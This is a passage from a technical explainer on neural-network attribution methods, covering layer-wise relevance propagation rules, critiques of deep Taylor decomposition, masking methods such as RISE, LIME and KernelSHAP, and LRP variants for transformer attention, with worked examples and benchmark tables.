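| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 0.27 | 1.73 | 2 |
| z⁺-rule | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |
| z-rule at the output, z⁺-rule below | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley values, baseline of zeros | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

Under the z⁺-rule, h₂ gets no relevance because its contribution to the output is negative. All the relevance goes to h₁, which divides it between its inputs in the ratio 1 to 2. This removes the evidence against the output, so x₁ appears to support an output that it lowers. With the γ-rule, the relevance of x₁ changes sign at γ = 0.5.

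According to *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021), a larger γ, especially in the lower layers, gives more robust maps that are empirically closer to Shapley values. This can't hold for every increase in γ, because in the small network a γ of about 0.15 reproduces the Shapley values and anything larger overshoots them.

The scores total 6 under the αβ-rule because unit h₁ has no negative contributions, so the rule doubles its relevance and subtracts nothing. The rule conserves relevance only at units with contributions of both signs, and even there the scores can grow. With α = 2 and β = 1, a relevance of 1 becomes +2 and −1 after one layer, and can become +5 and −4 after two. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2026) proves upper bounds on this growth that rise exponentially with the number of layers. This growth may explain why *Methods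 for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) found that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on the image network CaffeNet, while α = 1 and β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

### Why practitioners mix rules

Early users of LRP applied one rule to the whole network. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes the problems this causes in deep image networks. The z-rule gives noisy maps, because the gradient of a deep network varies erratically from one input to the next. The αβ-rule gives clean maps, but they hardly depend on which class the user asks about. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "Bernese mountain dog" looks much like the map for "tiger cat". With the z⁺-rule, repeated averaging over positive weights obscures what the upper layers contribute.

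The usual remedy is to choose a rule for each kind of layer:

- In the fully connected layers near the output, users apply the z-rule or the ε-rule, which keep the evidence for and against each class.
- In the convolutional layers, they apply the αβ-rule or the γ-rule, which suppress the noise.
- In the first layer, or the first few, they often apply a *flat* rule that divides each unit's relevance equally among its inputs. Using it in more layers gives a coarser map, which might highlight the whole area of the cat instead of the pattern of its fur.

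In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues justify treating convolutional layers differently. Many such layers in a row make it hard to tell whether an individual pixel helped or hurt the prediction, so it is more practical to score pixels in groups, and favouring positive contributions has this effect.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested the mixed recipe on two photograph collections in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. They measured the share of a map's positive relevance that fell inside the box, which was larger with the mixed recipe than with one rule throughout. This is good evidence for the recipe only if the networks use the objects to classify the images. They checked this by covering either the object or the background, and the score of the correct class fell more when the object was covered. So the assumption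 holds on average, though not necessarily for every image. The measure also ignores negative relevance, so it can't show whether a map correctly identifies evidence against a class.

The choice of rules varies between fields. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) reports that the ε-rule alone, with a small ε, works well on convolutional networks that process text. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses ε = 1 in the fully connected layer of a tissue classifier and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers. Whether ε = 1 is small depends on the size of the weighted sums. In the small network above, it absorbed over 40% of the relevance.

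### What the user has to choose

The user first chooses an output to explain, usually the logit of the predicted class. If the chosen logit is negative, the αβ-rule can reverse the sign of every score. The user must also decide what to do with the biases' relevance, which rule to use in each layer, and what values to give ε, α, β and γ.

Some layers need special handling. For max pooling, Samek and colleagues suggest giving all the relevance to the input with the largest value. They merge batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activities, into the neighbouring layer before running LRP.

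*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis* tested several numerical settings on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by removing the highest-scoring parts of each image first. By this test, the maps were less faithful when β was too high or γ too low. For one network, the paper shows γ = 10 as too low and γ = 1,000 as appropriate, a value that a user who had tried 1 and 10 would have had no reason to test.

No theorem determines these choices. Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy a certain short list of axioms, but Sixt and Landgraf (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the theory behind LRP has no comparable result. They also quote a 2019 guide by the method's developers, which advises users to ask people "what kind of explanation is most understandable". This tests how plausible an explanation seems to people, and could easily favour a rule that hides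 inconvenient evidence.

LRP remains attractive despite these problems because each map needs only one backward pass, so a graphics processor can produce hundreds per second. The maps have also exposed faults in models, such as one classifier's use of a copyright tag to recognise horses.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon and colleagues tried to put the rules on a firmer footing. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by a linear formula around a chosen point. They choose a *root point* x̃, an input for which the output is 0, so that

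f(x) ≈ Σᵢ (slope of f with respect to xᵢ at x̃) × (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

Each term is then one feature's score. If the network detects buildings, a good root point would be the input photograph with the building blurred out. The root point serves much the same purpose as DeepLIFT's reference.

A good root point for a whole network is hard to find, and the nearest one may look identical to the original image. *Deep Taylor decomposition* avoids this by treating each unit's relevance as a function of the layer below and finding a separate root point for each unit.

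For a single ReLU, we can start from the actual input x and move in some direction v until the unit's weighted sum reaches 0. Input i then gets this share of the unit's relevance:

wᵢvᵢ / Σₖ wₖvₖ

Different directions give different LRP rules. For h₂ in the small network, with inputs (1, 2) and weights (2, −0.5), three of these rules give the following results.

| Direction | Root point | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Rule |
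|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink all inputs towards 0 | (0, 0) | 2 | −1 | z-rule |
| Take the shortest path | (0.53, 2.12) | 0.94 | 0.06 | w²-rule |
| Shrink only inputs with positive weights | (0.5, 2) | 1 | 0 | z⁺-rule |

Input x₂ lowers the activity of h₂, yet its share can be negative, slightly positive or zero, depending on the rule. The w²-rule in effect gives x₂ a little credit for not being higher, because the smallest change to the inputs that switches h₂ off includes raising x₂ from 2 to 2.12.

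Montavon and colleagues choose between the rules based on the values the inputs can take. They use the w²-rule if any number is possible and the z⁺-rule if the inputs can't be negative, as with ReLU outputs. For pixels, which have a lowest and a highest value, they derive a *zᴮ-rule*. It compares each pixel with whichever of those two values would suppress the unit more. A black pixel can therefore get credit, whereas the z-rule never gives credit to an input of 0.

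Montavon and colleagues prove that with the appropriate rule, the scores for a network with one hidden layer are never negative and add up to the output. The proof requires that no bias is positive. The smoke detector network doesn't meet this condition, because both its biases are 1. They also say that ruling out negative scores amounts to assuming that no pixel contradicts the prediction. In the small network, x₁ does contradict the prediction, but the z⁺-rule's scores don't show it.

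In another experiment, a network learned to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Deep Taylor decomposition put most of the relevance on the target digit and conserved the total. A single Taylor expansion of the whole network also found the target digit but lost much of the relevance. The experiment does little to show that these rules are better, because the proof already guarantees conservation and even the simple gradient-based map found the target digit.

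### Does the theory hold up?

Extending the argument to deeper networks requires the further assumption that each unit's relevance is roughly its activity times a constant. Samek and colleagues defend this by noting that the supposed constant depends on the activities only through nested sums, which dilute the effect of any single activity. On this view, LRP's rules "no longer appear to be heuristically defined".

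Sixt and Landgraf disagree, and their first objection is about where the root points lie. A ReLU network is linear in patches, with a constant gradient inside each patch, and the Taylor formula is exact only if the root point and the input lie in the same patch. Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer doesn't enlarge the region in which a valid root point can lie. The LRP rules don't ensure that root points stay inside that region.

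They checked this on a network with three layers of ten units, using 1,000 random inputs. Every rule they tried produced some root points where the gradient differed from the gradient at the input, so these points must lie in other patches. Some root points had the same output as the input, and comparing two inputs with equal outputs can't explain either output. The network was small and had random weights, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in trained networks. But it does show that the theory's conditions can fail, and deeper networks can have far more patches.

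The second objection is more damaging. Sixt and Landgraf prove that if the root points stay fixed as the input moves within a patch, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to the gradient times the difference between the input and the root point. When the root point is zero, this is gradient × input, the noisy method the theory was meant to improve on.

Alternatively, the root points can move with the input, as they do under the z⁺-rule. Each step down the network uses the slope of the relevance in the layer above, which then depends partly on how the root point moves. The theory restricts where a root point may lie but not how it may move, so someone could choose the movement to produce any scores they liked. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory can justify virtually any explanation.

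Samek and colleagues' account came before this critique and addresses only part of it. They say that the z-rule's root point, at the origin, is too far from the data and brings in irrelevant factors, and that the ε-rule's is closer. This is a reason to prefer the ε-rule, but a closer root point can still be in the wrong patch. The critique means that the derivation gives us little reason to trust LRP's maps, though it doesn't show that the maps are wrong, since a rule with no good derivation might still pass direct tests.

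### LRP as a game

Montavon and colleagues' theory also did not derive the general αβ-rule. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives it from game theory. Two players move backwards through the network from the output to the inputs. At each unit, the player whose turn it is decides whether to stop. In the version that yields LRP, that player also chooses which unit to visit next. Crossing a negative weight passes the turn to the other player. An input's score is the total weight of the routes that arrive there on the first player's turn, minus the total weight of those that arrive on the second player's turn.

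In the simpler of the paper's two games, the weights alone determine how the routes divide, and the scores equal the gradient. In the small network, the route from y to x₁ through h₁ has weight 1 and belongs to the first player. The route through h₂ has weight 1 × 2 = 2 and crosses one negative weight, so it belongs to the opponent. The difference is −1, which is the gradient for x₁. For x₂, the route through h₂ crosses two negative weights, so it belongs to the first player. The total is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which is the gradient for x₂.

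The second game rewards players for spreading their choices instead of always taking the best route. A setting called the temperature controls how widely they spread them. At a temperature of 1, a player chooses each unit with a probability proportional to its contribution, and the scores equal those of the αβ-rule. At h₁, where the contributions are 1 and 2, the probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to 1/5 and 4/5, which concentrates the map on the strongest route.

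This gives every αβ-rule a precise interpretation, but it doesn't determine which one to use. The paper says it chose its games to recover existing backward rules, and users must still choose α, β and the temperature. It presents this freedom as an advantage, because users can adjust the game to get sharper or more robust maps. On an image transformer, one adjusted version of the αβ-rule located objects better than every other method compared. The paper chose among settings by testing how well the maps located objects, the same kind of test that Kohlbrenner and colleagues had used.

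## How does random masking measure importance without looking inside the model?

DeepLIFT and LRP require someone to choose a rule for every kind of layer. Masking methods need no such rules because they don't depend on what the layers are, but the user still has to decide which parts of the input to hide together and what to put in their place.

### From one patch to many

The simplest masking method is occlusion, which slides a covering patch across the image and records each drop in the output. The *RISE* paper, which used occlusion for comparison, moved a 64 × 64 patch across 224 × 224 images in steps of 8 pixels. That takes 441 runs of the model if the patch stays inside the image.

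Occlusion scores each patch by how much the output changes when only that patch is covered. Both smoke detectors get 0, because covering either one alone doesn't change the output. A larger patch could cover both, but only if they are close together.

RISE hides many separate parts at once:

1. Draw a 7 × 7 grid and set each cell to 1 (keep) or 0 (hide), with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 × 256 pixels, blending neighbouring cells so that the edges fade gradually.
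3. Cut out a 224 × 224 piece at a random position, so that the cell boundaries fall in different places each time.
4. Multiply the image by this mask, run the model and record the probability of the class.
5. Repeat thousands of times, then average the masks, giving each one a weight equal to the probability it produced.

RISE uses such a coarse grid for two reasons. Switching individual pixels on and off can change a network's output erratically, much as adversarial noise does. It would also allow 2 to the power of 50,176 masks. The coarse grid reduces that to 2 to the power of 49, which is still far too many to try, so RISE takes a random sample.

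The formula for the score of pixel λ is

S(λ) = 1 / (N × p) × Σₙ f(I ⊙ Mₙ) × Mₙ(λ)

where I is the image, Mₙ is the n-th of N masks, ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel, f is the model's output, and p is the probability that a pixel stays visible. If we ignore the blending, Mₙ(λ) is 1 when the mask keeps the pixel and 0 when it hides it. The sum therefore adds up the outputs for the masks that keep λ. There are about N × p of those, so the division turns the sum into an average. In other words, RISE estimates the mean output given that the pixel is visible:

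E[f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1] = (1/p) × Σₘ f(I ⊙ m) × m(λ) × P(m)

This holds because the probability of a mask m, given that λ is visible, is P(m)/p if m keeps λ and 0 if it doesn't. With blending, a pixel can be partly visible, so the score becomes an average weighted by how visible the pixel was.

### What the scores mean

Let's add a third input, i₃, that has no effect on the smoke-detector network, and keep each input with probability 1/2. The output depends only on the first two:

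| i₁ | i₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| hidden | hidden | 0 |
| visible | hidden | 1 |
| hidden | visible | 1 |
| visible | visible | 1 |

The output is 1 whenever i₁ is visible, so i₁ has a RISE score of 1, and the same is true of i₂. Whether i₃ is visible doesn't affect the output, so its score is the average output over all four rows, 3/4.

RISE therefore finds both detectors, which the gradient and occlusion missed. But its scores can't be read as contributions, because they add up to 2.75 when the output is only 1, and the useless input gets 3/4. Every RISE map has a background level like this, and the scores are meaningful only relative to it.

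The level varies widely between images. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2020) shows one map with scores from 0.016 to 0.023 and another with scores from 0.375 to 0.550. No single threshold could separate relevant pixels from irrelevant ones in both. People usually stretch each map's colours from its lowest score to its highest, which visually removes the background but also makes a nearly flat map look as vivid as one with a strong signal.

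Hatakeyama and colleagues remove the background by subtracting the mean output when a pixel is hidden from the mean output when it is visible. In the example, i₁ and i₂ each get 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and i₃ gets 3/4 − 3/4 = 0. The correction needs no extra runs because it only changes the factor Mₙ(λ)/p in the formula to (Mₙ(λ) − p) / (p(1 − p)). A pixel that lowers the output now gets a negative score.

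When p is 1/2, these corrected scores are Banzhaf values, which political scientists use to measure voting power. A feature's Banzhaf value is its average effect over all subsets of the other features, with every subset counting equally. Covert and colleagues point out that RISE computes only the first half of this value, the average output when the feature is visible, and doesn't subtract the average output when it is hidden. Banzhaf and Shapley values are equal with two smoke detectors, but not with three. Each of three redundant detectors matters only when the other two are hidden, which happens a quarter of the time, so each has a Banzhaf value of 1/4. These values add up to 3/4, while the Shapley values of 1/3 add up to 1.

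### The 2018 results

The *RISE* paper compared its method with three others on ImageNet photographs, using two image networks that were standard at the time. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the class probability as one removes pixels, starting with the highest-scoring, so lower is better. The insertion score is the corresponding area as one adds pixels to a blurred image, so higher is better.

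| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE did best in every column, but it also used the most samples. It used 8,000 masks per image for ResNet50 and 4,000 for VGG16, while LIME used 1,000 samples, the number set in its code. Some of RISE's lead may come from running the model more often. In the deletion test on VGG16, it beat LIME by 0.0034, not much more than the standard deviation of 0.0025 across three runs of RISE. The deletion test also blanks out pixels much as RISE's masks do, which probably helps RISE.

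A second test, the pointing game, counts how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box that people drew around the object. The paper compared RISE with five methods that need access to the network, but left out Grad-CAM, LIME and occlusion. With VGG16 on the PASCAL VOC photographs, RISE hit the box 87.3% of the time, against 80.0% for the next best method. With ResNet50, it scored 88.9% and came third, behind Grad-CAM's predecessor CAM at 90.6%. On the harder MSCOCO photographs, RISE narrowly came first with VGG16 and came third with ResNet50. The paper warns that pointing accuracy may be weak evidence of what caused the prediction.

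RISE can help explain a model's mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, ResNet50 detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. The paper suggests that the training data contained too few black sheep, which would be easy to check and fix.

### LIME and KernelSHAP fit a line instead

LIME and KernelSHAP collect the same kind of data as RISE, but they fit a linear model to it and use the coefficients as the scores, whereas RISE averages the masks. For images, the parts are usually superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.

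In Covert and colleagues' notation, lightly adapted, the fit minimises

Σ over S of π(S) × [b₀ + Σ over i in S of bᵢ − v(S)]² + penalty

where v(S) is the output when only the parts in S are visible, bᵢ is the score of part i, and π(S) is the weight given to that mask. The penalty is optional. LIME often uses it to push small scores to zero, which keeps the explanation short.

The meaning of the scores depends on the weights. Covert and colleagues show that, with no penalty and every possible mask included, the same fit produces several familiar attributions with different weights. The last column shows the score each of three redundant smoke detectors would get.

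| Masks that count | Resulting scores | Each of three detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Only the full input and those missing one part | Leave-one-out scores | 0 |
| All masks equally | Banzhaf values | 1/4 |
| KernelSHAP's weights | Shapley values | 1/3 |

For d parts, KernelSHAP's weight for a mask that keeps |S| of them is

π(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of masks that keep exactly |S| parts. With ten parts, a mask that keeps one of them counts 70 times as much as a mask that keeps five. The weight is infinite when everything or nothing is visible. This forces the linear model to match the actual output and the baseline output exactly, and so the scores are complete.

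Superpixels make the estimation easier because an image may have fifty of them instead of 50,176 pixels. But Hatakeyama and colleagues note that the explanation can change when the software divides the image differently, and the RISE paper attributes LIME's weaker maps to superpixels. RISE doesn't need superpixels, but its 7 × 7 grid also limits the detail.

### Sampling noise and cost

RISE maps are noisy even when there is nothing to explain. Suppose a model outputs 1 whatever we hide, so the map should be flat. With 8,000 masks, a given pixel is visible in about 4,000 of them, give or take 45. The formula always divides by 4,000, so if we again ignore the blending, the scores vary by about 1% by chance. Neighbouring pixels tend to be hidden together, so this noise shows up as blotches that are easy to mistake for features. Dividing by the number of masks that kept the pixel would remove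 this particular noise.

The problem is worse when masking usually destroys the prediction. If a model recognised the object in only 2% of masked images, all the information would come from 160 of the 8,000 masks.

Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, tested whether RISE produces consistent maps when the random masks change. They ran it three times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 32,768 new masks each time. The three maps agreed for only 389 photographs. That number depends on a somewhat arbitrary cut-off, because maps counted as agreeing if the distance between them was below the most common distance in the sample. But they used four times as many masks as the original RISE paper, and one photograph that passed would have failed with 8,000.

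The choice of p matters too. Brunke and colleagues show a photograph of goldfish for which the maps never settled down at p = 0.5 but did at p = 0.1. The smoke detector example suggests one possible reason. Each detector scores 1 for any p, while the background scores 1 − (1 − p)², which is 0.99 when p is 0.9 and 0.19 when p is 0.1. So redundant evidence stands out best when most of the image is hidden. But a low p can be a problem for a model that needs two parts together, because at p = 0.1 only one mask in a hundred would show both.

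There is no safe setting for the grid either. Brunke and colleagues found that finer grids picked out individual objects more clearly, but made separate runs agree less on one photograph and more on another. The RISE paper reports that noise is a particular problem in images with objects of different sizes.

RISE therefore takes a lot of computation. It needs thousands of runs, while DeepLIFT needs one backward pass per reference, though Sarpong and Commey note that the runs are independent, so they are easy to do in parallel. Researchers have tried to get more out of each run. IASSA, an extension of RISE, chooses new masks based on the previous map. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes a 2022 method that replaces the plain average with a measure of statistical dependence and needs fewer samples. Meaningful Perturbations replaces random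 masks with a search for a small region whose removal lowers the output most, but the search uses gradients, so it doesn't work on a black box.

### What should replace a hidden pixel?

Most image networks can't accept an image with missing pixels, so something has to fill the hidden areas. RISE sets them to zero after the network's usual preprocessing, which for ResNet50 means filling them with the average colour of the training photographs. The model was not trained on photographs with large grey patches, so we can't be sure that its predictions for them tell us anything about the original photograph.

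*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) reports that blacking out patches of ImageNet photographs pushed ResNet-50's predictions towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network classified a flatworm with random patches missing as a crossword puzzle, which the mask resembles. Once a quarter of the image was hidden, the network's wrong answers mostly had little to do with the original object. RISE typically hides half the image. The soft edges of its masks may help, since they look less like a crossword, but Jain and colleagues found much the same problem with other fills and patch sizes.

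They also ran LIME with eight different fill colours. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked patches agreed between colours hardly more than randomly chosen patches would.

Brunke and colleagues found similar changes in RISE. They compared black, grey, white, average-colour and heavily blurred fills, and kept only photographs whose maps had stabilised, so sampling noise can't explain the differences. In one photograph, the fill determined how many of the people the map highlighted. In another, changing the fill moved the highlight from a bird's left wing to its feet.

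Blurring the hidden areas avoids hard edges and strange colours. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends either blurring or inpainting, in which a second model fills the gap with realistic content. Covert and colleagues object that blurring leaves large shapes such as mountains visible. Brunke and colleagues add that the light blurs in earlier studies could leave the class probability well above zero.

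Covert and colleagues argue from probability theory that hidden parts of an image should be replaced with realistic content. A classifier estimates the probability of a class given the whole image, so when part of the image is hidden, it should estimate the probability given the rest. The only consistent way to get that from the original model is to average its output over everything the hidden part could be, weighted by how likely each possibility is given the visible part. A fixed grey would be correct only if hidden pixels were always grey. KernelSHAP takes replacement values from other examples in the data, which is correct if the features are independent, but neighbouring pixels aren't.

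However, realistic content can give credit to features that the model ignores. Suppose the smoke-detector network doesn't use i₃, but i₃ always equals i₁ in the training data. If we hide i₁ and i₂ and leave i₃ = 1 visible, a good generator will fill in i₁ = 1, so the output is 1 and i₃ gets the credit. That is reasonable if we want to know what we can infer about the answer from i₃, but wrong if we want to know what the network computes. Covert and colleagues accept this, and say that other ways of removing features may suit the second question better.

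Another approach is to change the model. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the patches missing, which made its predictions much more stable under masking. But the explanations then describe the retrained network, which may not work the same way as the original.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a correction that takes less computation. In their main example, a network correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, but switches to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant patches and leave the tumour visible. They leave the network unchanged and apply a linear formula to its logits, fitted so that predictions on masked scans match those on the intact ones. With two classes, the formula has only six numbers to fit. After this correction, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest on the brain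 scans were better at preserving the prediction by themselves. But the fitting treats every changed prediction as an error, even when the mask has hidden the tumour, so it may also weaken some real effects.

Hatakeyama and colleagues use the fill colour instead of trying to neutralise it. Their method, MC-RISE, fills the hidden areas with several colours and draws a separate map for each. For a stop sign, the maps show that the red of the outer part matters to the classifier, which a single RISE map can't show.

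### Detectors, vision transformers and pathology slides

RISE needs a single number to average, but an object detector outputs a list of boxes with labels. D-RISE therefore chooses one detection to explain, measures how closely the detections on each masked image match it in position and class, and uses that similarity in place of the class probability. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) reviews D-RISE and two other methods for detectors, D-CLOSE and BODEM.

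Vision transformers can avoid the fill problem because they process an image as a set of patches, called tokens, some of which can be left out. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer usually kept its original prediction even when large parts of the image were removed this way, and that its wrong answers were still related to the original object. Leaving out tokens requires no fill colour, so the transformer's LIME scores can't depend on one. The scores could still be wrong, since the network may react oddly to an incomplete set of patches. Transformer Input Sampling combines the idea with RISE by sampling tokens instead of masking pixels.

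In a few fields, masked pixels have a natural fill value. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, explain classifiers of defects on silicon wafers, using maps in which zero already means "no wafer here". They ran RISE with 4,000 masks on four networks, two of them transformers. Its deletion scores were around 0.1 on all four, while the methods designed for each type of network scored between 0.21 and 0.53. The deletion test also set pixels to zero, as RISE's masks do, which again gave RISE an advantage. When they blurred pixels in the test instead, the ranking of the networks under the methods designed for them reversed.

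Pathology has no such natural fill. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, warn that a blanked-out patch on a tissue slide doesn't resemble real tissue and distorts the attribution. RISE also has to run the model thousands of times on a slide that can contain billions of pixels. Masking is still useful in pathology for commercial models whose vendors don't reveal the weights.

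## What changes when the network is a transformer?

Masking works on transformers much as it does on other networks, but the backward methods are harder to apply. LRP's basic rules are designed for layers that multiply their input by fixed weights, but a transformer also multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the input.

### Attention and layer normalisation

A transformer treats its input as a sequence of tokens, such as words, pieces of words or image patches, and keeps a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. An *attention* layer lets each token collect information from the others. The layer computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To update token j, it compares j's query with every key, which gives one score per token. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the average of the values with those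 weights:

zⱼᵢ = qⱼ · kᵢ / √d

Aⱼᵢ = exp(zⱼᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zⱼₖ)

oⱼ = Σᵢ Aⱼᵢ vᵢ

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors.

Suppose a token attends to two others with scalar values 4 and 8 and attention scores 1.10 and 0. Softmax gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5.

If 0.75 and 0.25 were ordinary trained weights, the z-rule would assign scores of 3 and 2 to the two values. But these weights also depend on the tokens, so some of the score may belong to them. Gradient × input assigns each factor in a product a score equal to the whole product. For 2 × 3 = 6, both factors get 6, so the scores add up to 12.

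*Layer normalisation* causes a different problem. It subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so (1, 3) and (10, 30) both become (−1, 1). Since multiplying the input by a positive constant doesn't change the output, the gradient × input scores add up to zero. In practice the sum is only close to zero, because the software adds a tiny constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. The share of relevance lost is variance / (variance + ε), so with a variance of 1 and an ε of one millionth, only about a millionth of the relevance remains.

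Ameen Ali and colleagues adapted LRP to transformers in 2022 and solved this problem by treating the standard deviation in layer normalization as a constant during the backward pass. The layer then only subtracts a mean and multiplies by a number, so the usual LRP rules apply. Later methods have mostly kept this solution.

### Two rules for attention

Ali and colleagues treated attention in the same way. Their method, CP-LRP (for "conservative propagation"), holds the attention weights fixed and sends all the relevance to the values:

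R(vᵢₚ) = Σⱼ (Aⱼᵢ vᵢₚ / oⱼₚ) × R(oⱼₚ)

where p indexes the entries of a vector. In the example, the values get 3 and 2. The queries and keys get nothing, so CP-LRP can't give a token credit for directing attention to another token.

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, split the relevance equally between weights and values:

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ (Aⱼᵢ vᵢₚ / 2oⱼₚ) × R(oⱼₚ)

R(vᵢₚ) = Σⱼ (Aⱼᵢ vᵢₚ / 2oⱼₚ) × R(oⱼₚ)

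An equal split gives the Shapley values of a product when the baseline is zero, because neither factor achieves anything without the other. AttnLRP then carries the weights' half back through the softmax:

R(zⱼᵢ) = zⱼᵢ × [R(Aⱼᵢ) − Aⱼᵢ Σₖ R(Aⱼₖ)]

Finally, it splits each score's relevance equally between the query and the key. (All these formulas leave out the small ε that prevents division by zero.)

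In the example, the values get relevance of 1.5 and 1, and so do the weights. The softmax rule gives the first score 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5) = −0.41. The negative sign makes sense because raising the first score shifts attention from the value 8 to the value 4. The second score is 0, so it gets no relevance.

The softmax received relevance of 2.5 and passed on −0.41. Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss. They argue that because softmax still produces equal weights when every score is 0, part of its output can't come from the scores and belongs to a hidden bias. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the full set of AttnLRP rules as conserving relevance locally, but the softmax rule doesn't.

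The softmax rule and the normalisation rule both come from deep Taylor decomposition, but the softmax derivation expands around the actual input and lets a bias absorb relevance, while the normalisation derivation expands around zero and allows no such loss. There are reasons for each choice, but Sixt and Landgraf objected to this flexibility, so evidence for the rules has to come from tests.

### How well AttnLRP did in its own tests

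Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens in order of relevance, first from most to least relevant and then in reverse, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means the ranking separates important tokens from unimportant ones more clearly. They used the image transformer ViT-B-16 on ImageNet photographs, and the language model LLaMa 2-7b on IMDB film reviews and next-word prediction on Wikipedia.

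| Method | ImageNet | Film reviews | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights across layers, and the version in the table also uses gradients. KernelSHAP scored 4.71 on ImageNet but required too much computation to run on the large language models.

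The ImageNet scores make the new attention rules look more important than they are. In that test, AttnLRP also used the γ-rule in its linear layers, while the CP-LRP in the table used the ε-rule. When CP-LRP used the γ-rule too, its score rose from 2.53 to 6.06, close to AttnLRP's 6.19. Nearly all the gain came from the γ-rule, which is older than AttnLRP. The language-model tests used the ε-rule throughout, so their results are better evidence for the attention rules.

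Another test had two models answer questions about passages from the SQuAD v2 dataset and checked whether the input token with the highest relevance score fell inside the correct answer. On Flan-T5-XL, it did 94% of the time with AttnLRP and 91% with CP-LRP. On Mixtral 8x7b, the figures were 96% and 50%. Mixtral uses another softmax to route each token to a few specialised subnetworks, and it also multiplies signals inside those subnetworks, so the choice of rule matters in more places. The test measures only plausibility, because a model may also rely on words outside the answer.

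CP-LRP's results also depend on the implementation. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks, not to the activation functions of the ordinary layers between them. Two papers reporting CP-LRP scores may therefore have tested different methods.

### The same product, grouped differently

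You and colleagues found that AttnLRP's equal split violates implementation invariance. Their example is y = x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where y = 24. A network can compute it in two ways:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out scores | 24 | 24 | 24 |

In the first row, x₃ and the product x₁x₂ each get 12, and x₁ and x₂ then share the product's 12. Grouping the inputs the other way swaps the scores of x₁ and x₃, although the function is the same. The leave-one-out scores are the same for both groupings because setting any input to 0 makes y = 0.

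If the equal-split rule handled all three factors in one step, it would give each input 8, which is its Shapley value. You et al. suggest a similar remedy for transformers, treating a larger part of the attention block as a single operation, but they haven't built it.

The problem also occurred in small trained attention networks that had no softmax and classified handwritten digits. Without a softmax, the software can multiply queries by keys first or keys by values first and get the same output. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79, and their correlations with the leave-one-out scores were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so a method can be invariant and still do badly on this test.

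A standard transformer has a softmax between the two products, which prevents this particular regrouping. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much AttnLRP's scores depend on implementation in the models people use.

### When two tests disagree

You et al. also compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP on BERT, an older language model, after fine-tuning it to tell positive from negative film reviews, using single sentences from SST and whole reviews from IMDB. The "removal gap" is again the difference between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant tokens first.

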